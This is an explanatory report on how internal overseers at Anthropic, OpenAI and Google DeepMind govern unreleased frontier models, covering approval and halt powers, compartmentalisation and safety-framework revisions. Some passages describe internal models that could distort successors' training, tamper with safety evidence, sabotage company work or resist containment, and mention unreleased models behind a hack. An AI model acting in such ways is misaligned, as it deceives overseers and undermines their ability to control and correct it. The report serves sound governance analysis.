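# Oversight Roles at Frontier AI Developers and How Much They Can See

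## Three oversight offices and the models they are meant to watch

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train some of the most capable artificial intelligence models, and each has assigned an internal person or group to oversee the severe dangers those models could pose. Anthropic has one staff member in this role, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). OpenAI has a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and Google DeepMind has an internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). Outsiders encounter only some of the models these companies build, so oversight of the rest depends heavily on what these internal overseers can see.

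A model here is a program that a company trains on large amounts of data so that it can write text or code, answer questions or operate other software. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. An internal model is one that its developer has not released to the public. Internal models include finished systems awaiting release and variants that researchers make to test an idea and may never release. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that made it, for example to write code or run experiments.

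A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. "Voluntary" needs some qualification because some laws rest partly on such frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among these laws. Anthropic still writes its own framework and can change it. It brought five versions of the RSP into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so any claim about what its overseer must do should specify the version.

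### Why a model matters before its release

Some risks, such as a customer getting help with a weapon, mostly begin at a model's release, because outsiders can't use the model before then unless someone steals it. But a model can also be dangerous before release, because developers use their own models heavily. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports Anthropic's own figure that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. Lines of code are a crude measure of who is doing the research, but they do show how far a fault in a model could spread through a company before anyone outside had used it.

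In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased system called "Model 2" in its latest Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of its released models and some internal ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The company had no plans to release Model 2, so a check that applied only at release would not have covered it.

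Internal use also gives a model some influence over later models. Anthropic's policy describes how this could go wrong if a company relies heavily on a model and gives it wide access to sensitive assets, and the model has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and conceal what it is doing. Even without being released, the model could deliberately or inadvertently distort the training of its successors, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside major AI companies. It adds that AI systems may come to do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and assessors would then have to allow for the possibility that a model has manipulated their evidence.

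The other concern is speed. If models do a large share of AI research, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to examine it. Under the RSP, Anthropic counts a threshold as met if its models could fully substitute for its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that likely relate to automated research. The second condition requires the company to observe or expect a doubled rate of progress, which is more demanding than it sounds because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one.

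On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. One day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but an outsider can test only the one about the released model. Some outside evidence exists for an earlier set of models. METR, a research organisation that assesses AI capabilities and risks, saw a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report on those models, along with extensive other non-public data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)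 that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive now wants legislation to address this prospect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. A developer's leader has commercial reasons to describe the company's technology as momentous, so the essay is weak evidence that this process is close, but better evidence that the people running these companies consider what happens before a model's release dangerous in itself.

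### The gap between public and internal models

The main evidence of how far internal models had surpassed public ones by late 2026 comes from people who work with them. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

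The report relies on anonymous sources, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but there are reasons to take it seriously. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputes the gap. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some of the internal models' work is also public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind harmful incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online.

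The gap seems to have widened quickly. In August Anthropic had described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one between its earlier models Opus 4.6 and Mythos. Anthropic was also less confident in that risk assessment than in previous ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, as Axios noted at the time. The August account comes from a company report and the November account from worried employees, so some of the apparent change may be due to the difference in sources. Mills's reporting concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can't be used to estimate the gap at Google DeepMind.

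Holding models back widens the gap, at least for a while. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Employees at both companies had already been debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Either course may well protect the public from misuse, but unless training also slows, it means that only insiders can watch more of the most capable systems.

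### Compartmentalisation

Not all insiders can watch the models either. AI companies have a strong reason to compartmentalise, which means restricting knowledge of a project to those who need it for their work. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run the model. Training methods are valuable too, and a departing employee can remember them more easily than the weights.

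Anthropic (2026) still includes its October 2024 security plan on the web page where it records changes to its policy. The plan provides for several clearance levels, role-specific permissions, and tiers of compartments to "limit blast radius from attacks and reduce insider risk". Staff would get access to model weights only temporarily, with a stated justification and another employee's approval. Anthropic wrote then that many of these measures were already in place but did not mark which ones. The current RSP also treats the models themselves as a possible threat. Its recommendations for the whole industry include internal compartments that would give an AI system fewer opportunities for sabotage.

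The same design has a drawback. When each person knows only one part of the work, nobody sees the whole unless someone has both the job of piecing it together and the clearance to do so. An engineer cannot raise a concern about a project they don't know exists. A manager may know that another team has a strong new model without knowing how that team is using it. An overseer's view is just as limited unless the rules make an exception.

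It is hard to tell from outside how severe this is at any of the three companies. Anthropic does try to limit it. Under the current RSP, at least 200 employees receive each final Risk Report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with as few redactions as possible. However, a Risk Report need not cover every internal model. The RSO presumably has a high clearance, since the officer approves deployments, but the policy's list of the RSO's duties does not specify one.

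### The three offices

The Responsible Scaling Officer, a post within Anthropic's management, is responsible for carrying out the RSP and must approve certain decisions about the company's models. GovAI notes that Anthropic committed to appointing such an officer in its first RSP, in September 2023. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held the post before October 2024, when Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over. Kaplan is the last holder on record, but no public confirmation from 2026 has turned up that Kaplan still has the job.

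OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of directors. OpenAI (2024) announced its creation on 28 May 2024, at first to make recommendations to the full board. Its original leaders were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five of the company's technical and policy experts also had seats. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and it oversees safety and security practices at both. Zico Kolter chairs it. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation announced the addition of Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government.

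The Responsibility and Safety Council is an internal group that reviews Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page calls it "longstanding" without giving a founding date, and names two co-chairs, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King. King still had that title in February 2026, when she co-signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). In August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes at Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to a chairman's role and Koray Kavukcuoglu took the lead, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, news emerged that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90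 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that some inside the company feared for the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. It is unclear whether the council moved with the team, or whether Ibrahim and King still chair it.

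### Four questions to ask of an overseer

An employee, a board committee and a review group are hard to compare, and their titles are little help. Asking the same four questions about each is more useful.

An overseer's mandate is what it may decide, and this differs by company. The central power is to approve at Anthropic, to halt at OpenAI and to review at Google DeepMind. Even a strong mandate does little good if the overseer never hears of the model in question, so what it is told matters too. An information right lets an overseer demand documents and answers. Without that right, it receives only what others choose to send, which may be plenty in a good year but very little when a launch is running late.

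An overseer's independence also depends on who controls the post, its pay and its staff. A more independent overseer may know less about the models. OpenAI's committee of May 2024 included the chief executive and the heads of several technical teams. Its members probably knew a great deal about the company's models, but several of them were also running the work under review. A committee made up entirely of outsiders would be freer to criticize, but it would learn most of what it knew from the people it was supposed to check.

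The last question is whether the overseer sees everything. That would require complete, current and checkable knowledge of every internal model, including who uses it and for what, which is hard to achieve when a company trains many models. When Axios asked about Model 2, Anthropic said that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions of models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

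## Authority to approve: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

An overseer has the power of approval if a decision can't go ahead without their consent. People who want to train or deploy a model must ask and wait for an answer, so the overseer doesn't have to notice a problem in time to step in. The value of this power depends on which decisions require approval and whether the overseer has firm grounds for refusing. The approval power of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer looks broad on paper, but the officer shares its best-documented use with the chief executive, and since February 2026 the company's rules have rarely specified when either of them should refuse.

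### Six duties

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, the officer's duties include:

- proposing updates to the policy as needed;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- overseeing the policy's implementation, including whether the work gets enough resources;
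- receiving and addressing reports that someone may have broken the policy;
- making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The policy requires the officer's approval only for "relevant" decisions about models and doesn't define the word, so an outsider can't tell whether the officer approves every new model, every new internal use of a model, or only the contentious cases. The policy also contains no general procedure for these approvals, with no rules on what evidence must accompany a request or how long the officer may take to decide.

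The power to interpret the policy may be the most important on the list, because many provisions depend on words like "significantly" and "plausible". For example, Anthropic has to include an unreleased model in a Risk Report only if it thinks the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. The interpretation of "significantly" therefore partly determines which models receive a full assessment.

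One person, the RSO, proposes rules, interprets them, implements them, approves decisions under them and hears complaints about breaches. There is a practical case for combining these jobs. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at Anthropic and reported to the RSO, has described an officer who meets regularly with many departments and takes part in decisions across the company. Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) needed work from engineers, staff who handled customers' complaints and staff who managed partnerships. Somebody had to coordinate that work, which an outside inspector couldn't easily have done. But a person who has spent months building a safeguard isn't the ideal judge of whether it is good enough.

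About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether the company followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewer could confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a report, but could not determine from this check whether the approval was justified.

### How a Risk Report gets approval

Outsiders can follow the approval process most closely for Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Its subject-matter experts assess the risks and write a draft. They then ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders too. The drafters may revise the report in response. The approvers also receive the comments, so they can read objections that the drafters didn't accept.

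The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They must then promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board. The directors and trustees therefore usually learn of these decisions after management has made them.

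This duty to notify them begins only "following approval", so the clause wouldn't oblige anyone to tell the board if the RSO rejected a report or sent it back. The trustees might still hear about it, because Anthropic also promises them regular briefings on developments related to its Risk Reports.

Timing also weakens the process, because most models in a Risk Report are already running when the chief executive and the RSO approve it. Each report covers models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic doesn't publish one with each new model. If the company has started using a significant internal model since the previous report, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The RSO's general duty to approve deployments should cover such a model before its use begins, but Anthropic hasn't published a procedure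 for that duty.

The August 2026 Risk Report gave outsiders some idea of what happens at that earlier stage. Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes a formal review that Anthropic now carries out before it deploys a model internally. Staff began with a limited deployment of Model 2 in places with better controls. Its review was much shorter than a full assessment, consisted mostly of discussions among "key stakeholders", and relied mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz was glad to see a review at all, but pointed out that if internal deployment is the biggest danger, the main review should arguably come first. The RSO was presumably one of the stakeholders, though his description of the review doesn't mention the officer.

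Outside reviewers also normally see a risk report only after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. When Anthropic carries out a full external review, it gives reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic issued the first Risk Report under version 3 in February 2026, and METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research on 8 May. METR posted one review of the report as it had received it and another that anticipated changes to the public text, and advised readers to rely on the first. It isn't clear how far METR's comments prompted those changes, but the report could evidently still change after approval.

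### When the case depends on competitors

The chief executive and the RSO can't approve a Risk Report by themselves in one situation, which involves the difference between absolute and marginal risk. A model's absolute risk is all the danger that remains after its developer applies safeguards. Its marginal risk is the danger it adds to a world that already contains other companies' models. Suppose a rival has released a model that gives weapon-makers substantial help, and Anthropic has built one that would help them about as much. Releasing Anthropic's model could carry a high absolute risk but a small marginal risk, since anyone Anthropic turned away could use the rival's model.

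This reasoning can be sound, but it is also convenient for companies. Several could each point to the others and carry on, and the total danger would stay high. Anthropic therefore requires explicit approval from both the board and the LTBT if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward. Disclosure rules also apply when the company considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this kind of comparison. The report must then describe what Anthropic knows about its competitors' models and safeguards and how this affected its assessment. It must also discuss the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

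The policy doesn't say who decides whether the comparison plays a major or minor role. That decision probably falls to the RSO, who interprets the rules. The RSO would then be deciding whether to hand over part of their own authority. The August report discussed both kinds of risk, as Mowshowitz notes, but it rated the absolute risks as low, so Anthropic probably didn't need the exception.

### If the chief executive and the officer disagree

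The policy is most naturally read as requiring both the chief executive and the RSO to approve a Risk Report, which would let either block it. If they disagree, the policy provides no tie-break, no deadline and no duty to take the dispute to the board, even though Anthropic brings the board in when a case depends on competitors. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or who can remove one. If the chief executive can replace an RSO who refuses to approve a report, the RSO's veto may not last long. Anthropic may well have an internal rule for this, but none has turned up in public.

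A similar problem affects changes to the policy. Under the list of duties, the RSO proposes updates, but under a later clause the chief executive and the RSO propose them, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. Read strictly, the later clause means that an RSO who wanted tougher rules would need the chief executive's support to formally propose them to the board.

The RSO can apparently use one power alone, which is to trigger a full external review. Anthropic must obtain this review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that it leaves out too much. An RSO who lost an argument with the chief executive could therefore still bring in outside reviewers. This wouldn't stop a model,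 and it only applies to very capable ones, but it may soon matter because Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold.

### The office before version 3.0

When Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, Anthropic published an account of where it had fallen short in the policy's first year. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or make several attempts, and such weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

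Version 2.0, which took effect that month, expanded the RSO's duties and introduced formal reports on models' capabilities and safeguards to give decision-makers the evidence in one place. Anthropic dropped advance board approval of its evaluations because the best tests changed too often, which left more to the judgment of people inside the company. AI Productivity reported that Anthropic was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling, which suggests there was more work than a chief science officer could do alongside other duties.

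The main safeguards decision of Kaplan's first year came in May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Each level is a group of safeguards suited to a certain level of danger. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model posed a low risk of helping a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, although it had not shown that the model could do so. It also wrote a report for the board and the public explaining why it thought the new protections met its standard.

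In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the standard. Version 2.2 of the policy removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but the change illustrates how awkward it is for one officer to help shape a standard and also judge whether a model meets it.

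### The dispute over version 3.0

Until February 2026, the RSO had a fairly definite standard for judging a model. In version 2.2, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped this. The chief executive and the RSO now judge whether a risk assessment is adequate, and a Risk Report has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The most demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections, as GovAI stresses, but loosened its commitment to stronger ones later.

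Anthropic is still obliged to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated research threshold. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The company admits that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether either situation applies. Neither would apply in a close race in which some developers are careless. The RSO can still refuse approval, and version 3.1 made it explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, but refusing is now a choice, whereas before it at least appeared to be an obligation.

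Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, argued that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. Acknowledging a high risk in a Risk Report and then defending deployment would attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports. They suggested, among other things, that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability, which would have reduced its reliance on the RSO.

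However, the old pledge had never been absolute. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second widened this to cases where another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, which is partly why they came to see the rewrite more favourably. They concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments the company wouldn't keep, but they remained uneasy that Anthropic would largely be reporting on itself.

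Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had a more basic objection to the old arrangement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed defences against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to build them in time, so the company would have had to pause, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation. His argument applies especially to an RSO, whose own finding would have triggered the pause.

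Karnofsky also thought that pausing alone would achieve little. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive similarly saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky describes a grey zone in which a developer can't show that a model is safe but can't convince anyone that it is dangerous either. His example is Anthropic's decision to tighten its safeguards for Opus 4. More than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that stopped work on such grounds would look alarmist and give an advantage to less careful rivals.

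Later events partly support both sides. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against people's intentions, from "very low" to "low", and in November it declared the automated research threshold met. Both announcements were probably easier to make once they no longer implied a pause, as Karnofsky had predicted. But the August finding had little visible effect on the pace of work, and Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic did pause general releases of new advanced models at the end of November, so it can evidently pause without having promised to. That pause applied only to releases, though, and the policy's critics had also worried about training.

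### Approvals and refusals on the record

Particular decisions are difficult to connect with the RSO because Anthropic tends to present them as the company's. Two weeks before version 3.0, for example, Anthropic wrote, "Our determination is that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross" a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked. To compensate, it published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work. Readers can see the company's conclusion and some of its doubts, but not whether the RSO shared them.

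Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the technical report on the model, it did so because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, not because the RSP required it. In a test of exploiting unknown security flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6. GovAI notes that version 3.0 of the RSP had removed the policy's references to cyber operations. The RSO may have had a say in the decision, but one of Anthropic's clearest cases of holding a model back did not depend on the RSO's authority under the policy.

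Anthropic's own reporting also shows that approval is fallible. Mowshowitz notes that the August report retroactively changed a February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

No refusal by an RSO is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because Anthropic has no duty to publish refusals. An officer who objects early may also get a plan changed before anyone submits it for formal approval. To outsiders, this would look like a delay, an extra safeguard or a smaller deployment. Model 2's limited start inside the company could have resulted from such an objection, or it could have been the plan all along.

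## Authority to halt: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When an overseer has the power to halt releases rather than approve them, a release goes ahead unless the overseer steps in. If the overseer hasn't had time to read a model's safety evaluations by the planned launch date, the launch can still go ahead, whereas a rule requiring approval would postpone it.

Someone with the power to halt a release therefore has to do more. They have to hear about the release in time, find the flaw in someone else's case, and take responsibility for stopping a product that customers may already expect. But the power suits part-time overseers, who can let routine releases pass and concentrate on the worrying ones.

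OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a model. OpenAI has confirmed this in commitments to two state attorneys general, so the power has a stronger legal basis than the approvals of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The same commitments mention a right of approval, but the documents that would explain how far each power extends aren't public.

### From advice to oversight

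The original committee, formed in May 2024, could only advise the full board. Its first job was to review the company's safety processes over 90 days, as OpenAI was starting to train its next frontier model. In June OpenAI added new board member Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to the committee.

The 90-day review led OpenAI to announce that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board (*An update on our safety & security practices*, September 2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, with Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman as the other members. Altman, the chief executive, and the company's technical and policy experts left the committee.

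Company leaders would now brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it would receive regular reports on current and future models. It also gained the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed any safety concerns. That phrase left it unclear whether the four members could delay a release by themselves or needed the rest of the board's support. The first release that OpenAI said the committee had reviewed was o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The committee reviewed its launch criteria and safety test results, but OpenAI didn't disclose what the members thought of them.

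### The commitments to California and Delaware

The committee nearly lost its role three months later. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The PBC would run its own affairs, and the nonprofit would concentrate on charitable work in areas such as health care and education. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change, the nonprofit would have had no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder. That would have given a safety committee of the nonprofit's board little to oversee.

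Two attorneys general could object to the restructuring because OpenAI was a charity. The California attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The Delaware attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. After long negotiations, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of the public benefit corporation and made a series of commitments, and both attorneys general agreed not to object.

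The California Attorney General (2025) recorded these commitments in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, dated 27 October 2025. It gives the SSC three main powers:

- It oversees and reviews OpenAI's safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. The nonprofit's board had granted this authority in a written resolution of 15 September 2024.
- It has "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security, under a contract between the PBC and the nonprofit. This right is meant to match the practice before the reorganisation.
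- It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The committee's power to halt a release is unusually strong because it doesn't have to show that anybody broke a rule. It could stop the release of a model that had passed every test in OpenAI's safety framework. Members must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make such decisions, and the chair may attend board meetings of OpenAI's public benefit corporation.

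Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a statement of no objection the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the SSC "a critical decision maker" on safety and describes its power to halt releases in almost the same words as California's memorandum. Jennings made these commitments a condition of the statement. OpenAI therefore has to satisfy two states, and one could still pay attention if the other stopped.

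The California memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy on its own, but OpenAI can't do that with the memorandum. The nonprofit can still make material changes to the committee's powers without the attorney general's permission, as long as it notifies the attorney general first. The memorandum requires at least 21 days' notice for some other changes, such as a new mission for the PBC, but sets no such period for changes to the SSC. It also sets no penalty for a breach.

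### Release, training and internal use

The committee oversees development as well as deployment, so it can examine how OpenAI trains and tests unreleased models. Whether it can stop that work is less certain. If OpenAI trained a model that it never meant to release and let its staff use it to write code, the committee could ask about the safeguards but might not be able to order the company to switch the model off.

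The wording about halting suggests that the SSC might not be able to shut down an internal model, though it could probably insist on closer monitoring. A release is the only thing either state specifically mentions the committee halting, and "up to and including" implies that halting a release is its most drastic measure.

The approval right may go further. It applies to the PBC's safety and security actions "as described above", and the passage above refers to both development and deployment. Starting a risky training run or giving an unreleased model access to the company's systems could count as such an action. But the word "effective" before "approval right" is ambiguous. It could mean that the committee formally signs off on certain decisions, or merely that the PBC agrees to respect its objections.

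The contract and the 2024 resolution presumably settle the matter, but the public has seen neither. California's attorney general should have a copy of the contract, because the memorandum entitles the office to one. In a follow-up report, Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in force.

Even the narrower power would give the committee some influence over training, because the committee could warn that it would block a release unless researchers changed how they trained the model. This would work only for models the company wants to sell, and not for a model like Anthropic's Model 2.

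### The chief executive decides first

Most decisions about dangerous models at OpenAI start well below the SSC. The company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers models' abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. The latest published version appears to be version 2, from April 2025. For each area, OpenAI sets a "High" threshold, at which a model could significantly increase an existing danger, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it could create a new kind of danger.

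Before a deployment covered by the framework, staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report and considers whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for more thorough tests if the evidence is thin. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also reviews a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment.

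OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without its participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer appears, at least on paper, to have a veto over Risk Reports, but nobody at this level of OpenAI can veto the chief executive's decisions.

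The SSC sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and require reports and information from the company's leaders. Under the framework, however, the board, not the committee, has the power to reverse a decision. The memorandum, which came six months later, lets the committee itself require changes. It presumably takes precedence, since OpenAI signed it with a state government, but the company hasn't published a version of the framework that reflects it. The published version doesn't mention the PBC either, so since the reorganisation "the Board" could mean the nonprofit's board or the PBC's.

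The framework creates only a power to halt. The chief executive's decision stands unless somebody overturns it, and the text does not require the company to wait for the SSC before a launch. This power is broader than the one in the memorandum in one respect, because it is not limited to releases. The board can reverse "a decision" or impose a different course of action, so it could presumably overrule a decision to continue training.

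The SSC's control over the safety framework also seems weaker than OpenAI first suggested. In September 2024 the company planned for the committee to approve an integrated safety framework with clear launch criteria. Approving it would have let members influence even launches they never examined. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG recommends changes and the company's leaders decide whether to make them, as they do with all the SAG's recommendations.

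In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the older document "the foundation" of its approach and said it includes practices beyond what the law requires. Not For Private Gain objects that California can penalise OpenAI for breaching the new framework, which doesn't assign the SAG its role in judging thresholds and safeguards. If that is correct, OpenAI could bypass the SAG without breaching the document that carries the penalties.

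The SSC depends on this testing being done well, but there is also some doubt about who now does it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.

### Two formal requests for a delay

For about its first year, outsiders could not tell whether the new committee had ever used its power. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, interviewed Kolter for the Associated Press a few days after the agreements with the two states. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one,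 because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter's word, "request", is weaker than the memorandum's "require". He may have been speaking loosely, or he may have been describing how the committee usually works, by asking politely for what it could insist on. He also made clear that the committee's interests went beyond catastrophes and included chatbots' effects on mental health. The Preparedness Framework excludes most harms of that sort because it deals with events that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

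Kolter was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the trial transcript as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. Kolter said that the company hadn't pushed back.

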